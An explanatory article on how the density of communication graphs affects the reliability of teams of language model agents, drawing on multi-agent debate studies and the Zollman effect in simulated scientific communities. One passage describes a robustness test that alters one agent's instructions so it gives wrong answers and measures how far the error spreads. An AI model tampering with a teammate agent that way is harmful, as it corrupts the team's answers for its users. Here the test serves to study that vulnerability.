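# Does denser communication make teams of language model agents less reliable?

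## What do "denser" and "reliable" mean for a team of agents?

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. An agent is one running instance of such a model, with its own prompt and context, the text available to it as it writes. Developers sometimes have several agents work on a task as a team. The agents can all be copies of one model, because most models choose words partly at random and so give different answers to the same question.

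Communication in a team is denser when its agents read more of each other's writing. In some teams, every agent reads what every other agent has written, while in others each agent reads one or two others, or none. More reading gives an agent more chances to find its own mistakes but also exposes it to more of other agents' mistakes, so denser communication could make a team more or less reliable overall. Philosophers of science have studied a similar question about scientists. In some simulations, communities of scientists with few links settle on the truth more often than densely linked ones, which is called the Zollman effect.

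### One debate on one question

Much of the research on communicating agents concerns debate, a procedure in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a school arithmetic problem. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems does it hold? The answer is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595.

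Two agents first answered separately. One set up the equation wrongly, tried out values for the number of rubies, settled on 40 and gave a total of 225. The other gave 595. Each agent then received a new prompt that contained the other's answer and reasoning and asked for an updated response. The first agent accepted that there were 140 rubies but subtracted 35 from the number of emeralds, and arrived at 560. The second kept 595. After one more exchange, both answered 595. The procedure doesn't guarantee that outcome, because both would have ended on 225 if the second agent had adopted the first's original answer.

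With more than two agents, the agents may still disagree after the exchange, so the team needs a rule for picking one answer. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. Each agent first answers alone. In each later round, all agents simultaneously read the previous answers of the agents connected to them and revise their own. If they still disagree at the end, a majority vote decides the team's answer.

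### The communication graph

A communication graph is the map of who can read whose messages. Agents are its points and channels its links, and an agent's degree is the number of other agents to which it has a link. Density is the number of links divided by the largest number possible. For N agents and E links, Li and colleagues write it as

D = 2E / (N(N − 1)).

The 2 is there because N(N − 1) counts every pair of agents twice. Six agents make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. The complete graph, which links every agent to every other, has 15 links and a density of 1. The cycle, a ring that links each agent to its two neighbours, has 6 links and a density of 2/5. Li and colleagues compared these two graphs with two intermediate ones, which have 12 links (density 4/5) and 9 links (density 3/5). In each of the four graphs, every agent has the same degree, so the density is that degree divided by five.

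In other graphs, some agents have more links than others. In a star, one agent at the hub is linked to all the others, which are linked only to the hub. In a chain, the agents are linked in a line. With six agents, the star and the chain both have 5 links and a density of 1/3, but messages generally take more steps to travel through the chain. Average path length measures this difference. It is the mean, over all pairs of agents, of the fewest steps from one to the other. In a debate, each step takes a round of reading, so an answer at one end of the chain cannot influence the agent at the other end until the fifth round, while two rounds are always enough in the star.

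| Six agents | Links | Density | Degree | Average path length | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 15 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cycle | 6 | 2/5 | 2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Star | 5 | 1/3 | 5 at the hub, 1 elsewhere | 1.67 | 2 |
| Chain | 5 | 1/3 | 1 at the ends, 2 elsewhere | 2.33 | 5 |

The star has fewer links than the cycle but shorter paths, so density alone does not determine how fast an answer, right or wrong, can spread.

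Links can also run one way. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, defines a link as permission for one agent to send to another, with a separate link needed for the reverse. A fully connected team of N agents then sends N(N − 1) messages per round, or 30 for six agents (*Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, 2026). Direction affects how far errors can spread, because in a one-way chain a mistake by the first agent can reach all the others, but a mistake by the last agent can reach none of them.

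It also makes the word "chain" ambiguous. A one-way chain in which each agent reads only its predecessor uses 5 of the 30 possible links. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses "chain" to mean that each agent reads all the agents before it, which takes 15 links. Two experiments on "chains" may therefore differ threefold in density.

Most designers choose the complete graph. Motger and colleagues found it in 72.2% of the debate designs they surveyed, though that figure includes two-agent debates, where no other connected graph exists. They attribute the wider pattern of design choices to convention, with little systematic comparison behind it. The same choice arises in commercial tools. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can start "subagents", which ordinarily report only to the main agent and so form a star. It can also start an "agent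 team", an experimental feature in which any member can message any other. In one example from Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, five teammates pursue rival explanations of a software fault and try to disprove one another's theories, "like a scientific debate". Anthropic suggests choosing between these arrangements partly by whether the workers need to talk to each other.

### What changes along with density

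A comparison between a dense team and a sparse one can easily reflect other differences between them, such as team size. In a cycle, each agent reads exactly two others whatever the team's size, but density falls from 2/5 with six agents to 1/10 with twenty-one. In a complete graph, density stays at 1 however many agents join, while the number of others each agent reads grows with the team.

The number of rounds is another separate variable. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control* (2026) distinguishes routing, which determines who communicates, from stopping, which determines how long communication continues. More connections and more rounds can partly substitute for each other. In a six-agent cycle, every agent's first answer can reach every other agent within three rounds, compared with one round in a complete graph.

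The amount of text is the hardest thing to hold constant. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) kept the team at ten agents and varied how many of the other nine each agent read in a round. On one set of exam questions, going from two peers to nine raised the number of prompt tokens (the word fragments that models process) from 7,854 to 17,401. If the agents' answers change between those settings, the cause may be the extra opinions or the length of the prompt. A designer can partly separate the two by passing on summaries, as about a tenth of the designs in the survey by Motger and colleagues do.

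Finally, agents may have a channel between them but rarely use it. In a debate, every link carries a message every round, but a member of a Claude Code team sends a message only when it has a use for one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measures messages per turn. Its centralized teams, built around a coordinating agent, averaged 0.39, close to the 0.41 of its teams of debating peers, even though the two kinds of team have quite different communication graphs.

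### Four meanings of "reliable"

Reliability is a broad term in engineering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how severe the consequences of failure are. Studies of communicating teams mostly use narrower measures, four of which are relevant here.

**Accuracy of the final answer** is the share of questions on which the team's vote is right.

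**Settling on the truth** is a stricter standard, which a team meets only if all its agents end on the right answer. The simulated communities of scientists are judged by this standard. A team of six can vote correctly while two members still disagree, and a team can also settle on something false. *Who Convinced Whom* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports unanimous wrong answers separately from accuracy. The distinction matters in practice because a unanimous error comes without the warning of doubt that a split vote gives the user.

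**Losses against corrections** compares how many right answers agents abandon with how many wrong ones they fix. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, sort each agent's revisions into four kinds: right to wrong, wrong to right, right to right, and wrong to wrong. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, call a move towards the right answer "correction" and a move away from it "subversion". The change in accuracy shows only the difference between the two. A team that loses twenty right answers and corrects twenty wrong ones gets the same score as if it had changed no answers.

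**Damage from an injected error** is measured by deliberately making one agent wrong. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, took questions that a team had answered correctly, altered one agent's instructions so that it gave a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong too. They also did the reverse, planting a right answer where the team had been wrong. The choice of agent matters because, in a star network, only the agent at the hub can pass an error directly to every other agent.

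These measures can conflict. In an invented example, the same six agents answer 100 questions under two arrangements, A and B, starting from the same independent answers.

| Out of 100 questions | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote right before any communication | 70 | 70 |
| Right votes lost | 3 | 10 |
| Wrong votes corrected | 5 | 14 |
| Vote right at the end | 72 | 74 |
| All six agents end on the right answer | 50 | 68 |
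| All six agents end on the same wrong answer | 8 | 22 |
| Right final votes that one injected error overturns | 6 | 18 |

B gives more right answers and settles on the truth more often. It also loses more answers that were initially right, settles on falsehoods more often, and is three times as vulnerable to a single bad agent. Which arrangement is better depends on how often an agent makes the kind of error that was injected, for instance because someone has tampered with it. If that happens on a fraction f of the questions, and never turns a wrong vote into a right one, A gets 72 − 6f questions right and B gets 74 − 18f. B is therefore more accurate when f is below 1/6, and A is more accurate when f is above it.

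The claim that sparse links slow the spread of a wrong answer therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that they make the team's final answer more accurate. If A were the sparser arrangement, the tally would support the claim about spread and contradict the claim about accuracy in ordinary use.

### The vote without communication

A test of whether communication helps has to compare the team with one that does not communicate. An independent vote, which Choi and colleagues treat as a debate with zero rounds, takes the majority of the agents' first answers. It is a stronger baseline than a single agent. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. A debating team may therefore beat a single agent only because it has several answers to count.

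The arithmetic assumes independent errors, but copies of one model tend to get the same questions wrong. Batra and colleagues express the resulting loss as a number of effective voters. For three agents whose correctness has correlation ρ, that number is 3 / (1 + 2ρ), which gives three voters if ρ is 0, one and a half if it is 0.5, and one if the agents are always right or wrong together. Communication can raise ρ because an agent that adopts another's answer also adopts any mistake in it. If three agents agree after reading one another's messages, their agreement may therefore be little stronger evidence than one agent's answer.

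Debate also gives agents extra time to revise, which might help even without any contact between them. To separate the two effects, Batra and colleagues ran a control in which the same agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. To compare graphs, Li and colleagues generated one set of first answers and reused it at every density, so that no graph started with better answers by chance. Debate also requires more answers than a single round. Six agents that answer once and revise twice produce 18 answers, and a designer could instead collect 18 independent answers, from shorter prompts, and take a vote.

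## Why can fewer links help a community of scientists find the truth?

The Zollman effect comes from a model of people who learn by trying things and by watching others try them. The economists Bala and Goyal built the model in *Learning from Neighbours* (1998) to find out when a society of such learners ends up with the best option, for instance when farmers decide whether to plant a new crop. The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to scientists in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). An agent in this model is a simulated inquirer with a degree of belief, a rule for acting on that belief and a rule for changing it.

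### A choice between two treatments

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors who can prescribe an old drug or a new one. Treatment A, the old drug, succeeds with probability 0.5, and every doctor knows this. Treatment B, the new drug, succeeds with probability 0.5 + φ, where φ is a small positive number, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + φ or 0.5 − φ. Each doctor starts with a random credence, which is the probability they assign to B being better than A.

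In every round, each agent gives n patients treatment B if its credence is above 0.5 and treatment A if it is below. It then sees its own results and those of its neighbours in the communication graph, and updates its credence by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Zollman set φ to 0.001 and n to 1,000, so on average B cures 501 patients in a thousand and A cures 500.

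The agents are simpler than real scientists in two ways. They never try the treatment they think worse just to learn about it. Zollman defends this assumption by arguing that science rewards present success and that each researcher would rather leave unpromising experiments to someone else. The agents also learn nothing from which treatments their neighbours choose, only from the results. A real doctor might notice that a colleague still prescribes B after a bad month and infer that the colleague has heard of good results elsewhere. Bala and Goyal ruled out such inferences to keep the mathematics manageable.

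### What one batch of results does to a belief

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in terms of odds. A credence of 0.8 that B is better means odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. New evidence multiplies these odds by the probability of the evidence if B is better, divided by its probability if B is worse.

Suppose an agent gives B to n patients and k of them recover. If B is better, the probability of that result is proportional to (0.5 + φ)^k × (0.5 − φ)^(n − k). If B is worse, the two success rates change places. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor that multiplies the odds:

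((0.5 + φ) / (0.5 − φ))^(2k − n).

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. With φ = 0.001, each success multiplies the odds by 501/499, or about 1.004, and each failure divides them by the same factor. Results for A leave the odds unchanged, because A's success rate is 0.5 whether B is better or worse.

Now suppose that 480 of an agent's 1,000 patients recover on B. There are 40 more failures than successes, so the factor is (501/499)^(−40), or about 0.85. An agent with a credence of 0.9 drops only to 0.88, but one with a credence between 0.50 and 0.54 falls below 0.5 and abandons B. Even though B is the better treatment, about one batch in ten is this bad or worse, and 46% of batches contain more failures than successes.

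On a complete graph, every agent sees the batch and multiplies its odds by 0.85. On a cycle, only the agent that treated the patients and its two neighbours do, so in a community of ten, the batch doesn't change the other seven agents' odds.

### Why the mistake can be permanent

Zollman gives a small example of how a community can abandon a good treatment. Four researchers begin with the credences in the table below. C and D think the new treatment is better and test it, while A and B stay with the old one. The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each multiplies the odds in favor of the new treatment by two thirds.

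| Researcher | Credence before | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The probability of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If all four scientists share their results, nobody has a credence above 0.5, so nobody tests the new treatment again. Work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so the community never finds out that it was wrong. If D had not heard about C's test, D would have tested the new treatment again, and the community would have had a chance to recover.

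The trap exists because the agents' beliefs determine which evidence they collect. If results for the new treatment kept coming in whatever anyone believed, they would eventually outweigh a run of bad luck. Communities can get trapped only in the old treatment, because one that wrongly favours the new treatment keeps using it and so discovers its mistake. When Zollman made the old treatment the better one, every community ended up with it, and the graph affected only how long that took. Sparse links therefore protect only against giving up too early on a good option.

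### Shared luck and separate luck

*Learning from Neighbors* (1996), the working version of Bala and Goyal's economics paper, gives an example in which even an unlimited number of agents may not prevent this error. Infinitely many agents stand in a line. Each makes one trial per round and sees the results of the agents on either side, as well as those of the same five agents, whom Bala and Goyal call the Royal Family. All begin with a mild preference for B, which is the better option. If all five royals fail in the first round, every agent sees at least five failures and at most three successes, its own and its two neighbors'. This surplus of at least two failures turns everyone against B for good. If B succeeds 60% of the time, the probability that all five royals fail is 0.4^5, or about 1%, and adding more agents to the line does not reduce it.

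Without the Royal Family, the same society is certain to settle on B. The proof relies on agents whose neighbourhoods don't overlap, so one agent's bad luck doesn't affect another's. Suppose each of m such agents has a probability of at least λ of never seeing enough bad results to give up on B. The probability that all of them give up is then at most (1 − λ)^m, which approaches zero as m grows. One agent that persists is enough to lead the rest to B, because its neighbours see its results, switch to B, and produce results that persuade their own neighbours. When Bala and Goyal simulated finite rings of agents, the probability of failure fell roughly exponentially as the ring grew.

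On a complete graph, all agents see the same results, so the community gives up on B when its most optimistic member does. Suppose that member starts with a credence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. It will give up only if the accumulated results at some point become 9 times as likely under the false hypothesis that B is worse as under the true hypothesis that B is better. With φ = 0.001, that takes about 550 more failures than successes.

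The probability that this ever happens is about 1/9. The factor by which the results favour the false hypothesis starts at 1, and its average over all possible histories stays at 1. In a fraction q of histories, the factor reaches 9 and the community stops. In the rest, it eventually falls to nearly 0, because the evidence shows that B is better. The average is therefore about 9q, and since it must equal 1, q is about 1/9.

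For N agents with random starting credences, the same reasoning gives an average failure rate of about 1/(N − 1), as long as N is more than a handful. Ten fully connected agents should therefore find the better treatment in about 89% of runs. Each additional agent helps only because it might be more optimistic than the others.

The opposite extreme is a community with no links. Half of its agents start with a credence below 0.5 and never try B, and some of the others stop after unlucky results. Averaged over all starting credences, an isolated agent settles on B, the better treatment, only 31% of the time. At least one of ten isolated agents settles on B about 97% of the time, but it cannot tell the others. The complete graph has the reverse problem, because every agent would hear about a success with B, but all of them may have stopped trying it. A sparse but connected graph keeps much of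 the independence of isolated agents and also lets a success spread.

### What the simulations found

Zollman compared three graphs: the cycle, the complete graph, and the wheel, a cycle in which one agent is also linked to all the others. The wheel is a finite counterpart of the Royal Family. He ran 10,000 simulations of each graph at each size, with B as the better treatment. A run ended in failure when every agent had switched to A, and in success when every agent had a credence above 0.9999 that B was better.

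The cycle did best at every size, the wheel came second and the complete graph last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Figure descriptions for Computational Philosophy*, Zollman's plot shows the cycle's success rate rising from about 0.75 with four agents to nearly 1 in the largest communities, of about ten. The complete graph's rate rises from about 0.65 with three agents to nearly 0.9, close to the 0.89 calculated above for ten.

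The wheel could fall between the others because the agent at its hub misleads everyone, as the Royal Family did, or because extra links do damage whoever has them. The complete graph has no hub and still did worse than the wheel, which suggests the links are the cause. Zollman tested this further by simulating every possible graph of three to six agents, with 10,000 runs for each. Among the six-agent graphs, density predicted success better than any other common measure. Only clustering, the extent to which an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, added much to that prediction, and more clustering went with less success. Inequality in the number of links was not correlated with success.

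In four of the five most reliable six-agent graphs, removing any one link would split the community in two. The star and the chain both have this property.

Zollman compared 100 runs of the complete six-agent graph with 100 runs of the most reliable six-agent graph. After a round of poor results for B, about four times as many agents changed treatment in the complete graph. When only one agent was still using B, that agent was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round if the graph was complete. It had received one new batch of results in either case, so the difference must lie in its credence before the batch arrived. In a complete graph, the last user of B has already seen everyone else's bad results, and its credence is close to 0.5. In a sparse graph, it has seen fewer of them and can keep using B after another bad batch.

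Sparse graphs are more reliable but slower, because they delay the spread of good results as well as bad ones. Successful runs took far fewer rounds on the complete graph than on the cycle, and the gap widened with size because larger complete graphs settled faster while larger cycles settled more slowly. Across all the six-agent graphs, success rates ranged from roughly 0.8 to 0.9, and average times to success from roughly 200 to 1,400 rounds. Gaining a few percentage points of reliability could therefore take hundreds of extra rounds. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the problem. If patients are waiting, several hundred rounds of inferior treatment may do more harm than a slightly higher risk of a permanent mistake.

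Zollman warned against taking the absolute success rates seriously, since they change with the success rates of the treatments. Rosenstock and colleagues later found that the advantage of sparse graphs vanishes when the better treatment is easy to identify. In a later review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman concludes that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and its members' beliefs. Other simulations have nonetheless produced the same pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Philosophy*, Angere and Olsson essentially confirmed it over a larger range of networks with a separate model called Laputa, and it has also appeared in simulations of agents searching a landscape for its highest point.

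### Disagreement that lasts long enough

In 2010 Zollman published a second version of the model, in which agents are uncertain about both treatments instead of already understanding treatment A. They consider every success rate from 0 to 1. As Rosenstock and colleagues describe the simulation, an agent's belief about each treatment is a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. These work like a record of imaginary past trials, with α successes and β failures. The agent's estimate of the success rate is α / (α + β), and after s successes in n real trials it becomes (α + s) / (α + β + n). In each round, the agent uses the treatment with the higher estimate.

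An agent in this version can settle on the worse treatment without any bad luck. Suppose it initially estimates that treatment A works 25% of the time and treatment B 75%, when the true rates are 80% and 75%. The agent uses B, finds that it works about as well as expected, and never learns that A is better. Only a neighbour who tries A can correct the agent. Even so, the three graphs ranked in the same order as before, and among all graphs of up to six agents, the denser ones did worse on average.

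Zollman's explanation was that a community needs transient diversity. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* defines this as exploring rival theories in parallel for long enough to identify the best one, and then converging on it. A community may lock in an inferior theory if it agrees too soon, and it will keep spending effort on inferior theories if it never agrees.

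His historical example was the peptic ulcer. In the early twentieth century, some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers and others blamed stomach acid. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Palmer, examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory for more than twenty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it with work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. The case also fits the model in a second way, because one doctor persisted with the better option but lacked the links to convince anyone else. From 1958 John Lykoudis, working in Greece, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics, apparently with great success, but could not get the results published.

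Sparse links are only one way to preserve disagreement. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* also lists inertia in individual behaviour and noise in transmission. Zollman tested a form of inertia by giving agents stubborn initial beliefs, which in his model means large values of α and β. If two agents both estimate a success rate of 50%, one with α = β = 4 and the other with α = β = 50, then 8 successes in 12 trials raise the first agent's estimate to 60% and the second's to only 52%.

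In the original runs, α and β were random numbers between 0 and 4, so the results from a single batch of 1,000 patients far outweighed them. Zollman then raised the upper limit into the thousands for communities of seven agents. With a limit of 1,000, the graphs behaved much as before. Around 3,000, the cycle, the wheel and the complete graph did almost equally well, though slightly worse than the best graph did at very low or very high limits. At higher limits the order reversed, and the complete graph became by far the most reliable of the three.

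The complete graph improved because its agents were now too stubborn to drop a treatment after a few bad batches, even though they saw everyone's results. Sparse links had previously helped prevent such early rejection. The cycle got worse. An agent with α = 2,100 and β = 4,900 starts out believing that a treatment works 30% of the time. If the true rate is 50%, its estimate will not come within a tenth of a percentage point of the truth until it has seen about 1.4 million trials, or 1,400 batches. The agent has little reason to use that treatment itself, so most of those batches have to come from its neighbours, and on a cycle it has only two.

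Most of the cycle's additional failures were communities that still disagreed when the simulation stopped after 10,000 rounds. A majority in some of them may well have favoured the better treatment, but Zollman required unanimity and argued that a community still divided after so many experiments has failed. He suggested that the bacterial theory of ulcers might have been saved sooner if Palmer's study had received less attention or if its readers had been more stubborn, but that with both, the dispute might still be going on.

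## When does the advantage of sparse networks disappear or reverse?

Zollman expected the ranking of the three graphs to hold whatever numbers went into the model. In a footnote to the 2007 paper, he wrote that changing the gap between the treatments affects the communities' speed and reliability but never the order of the graphs. But his main simulations used at most ten agents and a better treatment that cures one extra patient in a thousand.

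Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model over a much wider range of settings. They varied treatment B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the number of patients per round from one to several thousand, and the community size from 4 to 100 agents. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times and measured the Zollman effect as the cycle's success rate minus the complete graph's.

### Easy problems leave nothing to fix

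With ten agents and 1,000 patients each per round, the cycle's advantage falls below two percentage points when B succeeds 51% of the time, and it is zero at 52.5% and above. The table compares the advantage with the chance that a round's results are misleading, meaning that B fails more often than it succeeds. It gives that chance for one agent's patients and for the pooled patients of five agents, since about half of a community of ten starts out using B.

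| Success rate of B | One agent's results mislead | Five agents' pooled results mislead | Advantage of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | 44% | roughly 10 points |
| 0.51 | 25% | 8% | under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | 0.02% | none |

In the top row, pooling hardly helps because 5,000 patients are too few to reveal such a small difference, so a complete graph mostly spreads noise. In the bottom row, the pooled first-round results are misleading in about one community in 5,000, so the complete graph almost never fails and a sparser graph has almost no failures to prevent.

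Smaller batches make the effect larger because they give agents more occasions to quit, not because agents need less total evidence when it comes in big batches. Suppose B's true success rate is 0.51 and a lone agent has a credence of 0.6 that B is better. The agent gives up once it has seen 11 more failures than successes. If it reconsiders after every patient, it has a 56% chance of giving up at some point during the first 1,000. If it waits for all 1,000 results, the chance is 16%, because later successes often cancel an early run of failures.

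Larger communities have less to gain from sparse links. The earlier estimate of the complete graph's failure rate, 1/(N − 1), is about 1% for 100 agents, so no other graph can improve on it by more than about one percentage point. In the simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, with B at 0.501, the complete graph of 100 agents succeeded in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle succeeded in 100% and took 1,977. Sparse links therefore prevented about nine failures per thousand runs, but decisions took about a hundred times as long on average.

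Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete graph beat the cycle in this model. Zollman's ranking may hold everywhere, with some differences too small for their simulations to detect. They object to the size of the effect, which was negligible over most of the range they explored. It was large in the settings where communities took longest to reach agreement.

They also point out that Zollman's results seem to lead to odd advice. Sparse links help when good data are scarce, so scientists would be advised to share less data in exactly those cases. They prefer remedies that let every scientist see everything but prevent hasty conclusions. Scientists could be more stubborn, keep testing options that look worse, or agree on how much data they need before accepting or rejecting a theory. Like sparse links, all of these keep an option under test for longer. Stubbornness also has a drawback,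 as Zollman's runs with extreme initial beliefs showed, and the simulations in *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023) likewise found that discounting good evidence delays a correct consensus.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Rosenstock and colleagues treat the model as an account of something that could happen in real communities, and Zollman told them he sees it roughly the same way. In his recent review, Zollman cites their work for the point that diversity of opinion matters little when a problem is easy, because individuals are likely to solve it on their own.

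### Agents that sometimes try the other option

The ranking reverses when agents explore enough. *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (Kummerfeld and Zollman, 2016) replaces the Bayesian agents with ones that follow a rule called ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε, an agent chooses the option with the higher average payoff in the results it has seen. Otherwise, it chooses the other option. The safe option always pays 0, while the risky option's payoffs have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9. The paper measures success by the average payoff over all agents and rounds, so a community scores lower for learning slowly as well as for settling on the worse option.

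The cycle earned more than the complete graph when agents explored little, but less when they explored a lot. Rosenstock and colleagues reproduced both results with eight agents, using ε = 0.05 for the first and ε = 0.35 for the second.

Exploration matters because it lets a team recover from a mistaken consensus. Suppose all eight agents have wrongly come to prefer the safe option. In Zollman's model, they would never test the risky one again. Here, each agent still tries it with probability ε, so the chance that at least one does so in the next round is 34% when ε is 0.05 and 97% when ε is 0.35. On a complete graph, everyone sees the result. On a cycle, an agent sees only its own results and those of two neighbours, so its chance of getting new evidence about the risky option is 14% at the lower ε and 73% at the higher one. When agents explore often, a mistaken consensus doesn't last, and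 the main effect of extra links is to bring each agent more evidence. When they rarely explore, most of the evidence about the risky option still has to come from agents that prefer it, so the team loses most of that evidence if they all switch to the safe option at once.

Both the advantage of sparse networks and its reversal depend on how difficult the problem is. With the original payoffs, a batch of 50 attempts at the risky option has a 22% chance of averaging less than 0, which makes the better option look worse. If the payoffs average 4 with a standard deviation of 3, that almost never happens. As Rosenstock and colleagues moved the payoffs toward these values, the difference between the networks shrank at both levels of exploration.

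These agents explore at a fixed rate, which may make the complete graph look better than it would if they chose how much to explore. In a review, Zollman explains that exploration is a public good because the explorer accepts a probably worse outcome, while everyone who sees the result benefits. An agent that can read all the others' results has an especially good reason to leave the exploring to them. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that scientists left to themselves may explore too little, and that institutions could sometimes help by encouraging risky, unpopular research.

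### A source that never changes its mind

Every agent discussed so far has reported its results honestly. *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) adds one that doesn't. Its example is diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. By 1954, none of four randomized trials, with more than 2,000 women in total, had shown that it worked, and the largest found that it increased miscarriages. Doctors still wrote around 100,000 prescriptions a year in the 1960s. Holman and Bruner attribute this largely to manufacturers, who kept recommending the drug through salesmen and reference entries regardless of the evidence.

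In their model, a company always tests its own drug and reports inflated results to every doctor. Suppose the company's drug works 50% of the time, a rival drug works 51% of the time, and the company's reports average 53%. If all the doctors use the better drug, only the company produces new results for its own drug. Sooner or later these results persuade a doctor to switch. That doctor's honest results then count against the company's, but if they persuade all the doctors to switch back, the company is again the only source of new results for its drug. The community can therefore never settle permanently on the better drug.

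Links between doctors help because they spread the honest results. If a doctor sees m honest batches for every batch from the company, its estimate for the company's drug will be about

0.50 + 0.03 / (m + 1).

This is below 0.51 only if m is at least three. On a cycle, a doctor sees at most three honest sources, itself and its two neighbours, so all three have to use the inferior drug to keep that doctor's estimate accurate. On a complete graph, any three doctors using the inferior drug can keep the whole community's estimates accurate, so the rest can use the better drug. In simulations with six doctors, the better drug accounted for 42% of use in the second thousand rounds on the wheel and 63% on the complete graph.

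The reversal depends on where Holman and Bruner placed the biased agent, a company that reaches every doctor at every density. Each added link therefore brings in another honest source. If the company were an ordinary member of a sparse graph, with only two neighbours, adding links could also give it a larger audience.

Adding links only contains the problem, since some doctors must always keep using the worse drug to expose the company's claims. Holman and Bruner therefore also let doctors adjust how much they trust each source. After every batch, a doctor tests statistically whether a source's results fit the doctor's current beliefs, and trusts the source more if they do and less if they don't. When the company inflated its results by eight percentage points, doctors with fixed links almost never ended up using the better drug, while those who could adjust their trust used it 80% of the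 time. Larger biases were easier to detect. The method sometimes failed for doctors whom the company had influenced early, because its later reports matched what they already believed.

### Pressure to agree with neighbours

Links can carry social pressure as well as evidence. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, recount how Charles Maitland, physician to Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, hesitated to perform an early form of smallpox inoculation in front of other English doctors, although he knew that it worked. Their agents learn as in Zollman's 2010 model but also prefer to do what their neighbours did in the last round. If a neighbours chose treatment A and b chose treatment B, an agent values A at

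k(a − b) + (its estimate of A's success rate),

and values B in the same way with a and b exchanged. The number k sets the strength of the wish to conform. The social part of the difference between the two options is then 2k(a − b).

Suppose ten agents with k = 0.1 choose between treatment A, which works 50% of the time, and treatment B, which works 55% of the time. On a complete graph, an agent whose nine neighbours split five to four in favour of A gets a push of 0.2 towards A, four times the real difference in success rates. If all nine choose A, the push is 1.8, and no evidence can outweigh it because estimated success rates differ by at most 1. On a cycle, an agent at the border between a group using A and a group using B has one neighbour in each group, so the pressures cancel and the agent chooses by the evidence. The better treatment can therefore spread around the cycle one agent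 at a time.

In simulations with five trials per round, communities on the cycle ended up using the better treatment in 87% of runs, compared with 57%, little better than chance, on the wheel, where the hub influences everyone and is under pressure from everyone. With almost no conformity (k = 0.0005), the differences between the graphs were small, and the complete graph did slightly worse than the others because of the ordinary Zollman effect. Conformity thus gives sparse graphs a second advantage, separate from the Zollman effect. The larger number of neighbours in dense graphs doesn't alone explain this advantage, since Weatherall and O'Connor obtained essentially the same results when the pressure depended on the proportion of neighbours choosing each option.

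Removing links can also make outcomes worse if it leaves tight cliques. Two complete graphs joined by a single link have less than half the possible links, but the members of each group put strong pressure on one another to conform. When k was high enough, between a quarter and a half of such communities split permanently, with one group using the worse treatment. An agent linked to the other group could learn from it that B was better and still conform to its own group.

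Conformity was harmful with one exception. Strong conformity could improve results on the complete graph when agents occasionally ignored social pressure and acted on their own beliefs. Some agents then kept minority beliefs for longer and occasionally tested them, which preserved the diversity that a complete graph usually destroys too soon.

### Selective reports of real results

An interested party can mislead people without inventing or distorting any data. In the 1950s, American tobacco companies promoted independent research that suited them, including in a pamphlet sent to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy by adding two kinds of agent to Zollman's community. Policy makers start out sceptical of the better treatment and learn from some of the scientists, but do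 no experiments. A propagandist reads all the scientists' results and passes on to the policy makers only those that favour the worse treatment. The propagandist does not influence the scientists.

In many runs, the scientists correctly agreed that B was better while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. The density of the scientists' graph affected this outcome by changing how long they took to agree. Scientists on a cycle take longer, and during the delay the policy makers hear from both sides. Whether the extra time helps the policy makers depends on which side is more persuasive in an average round.

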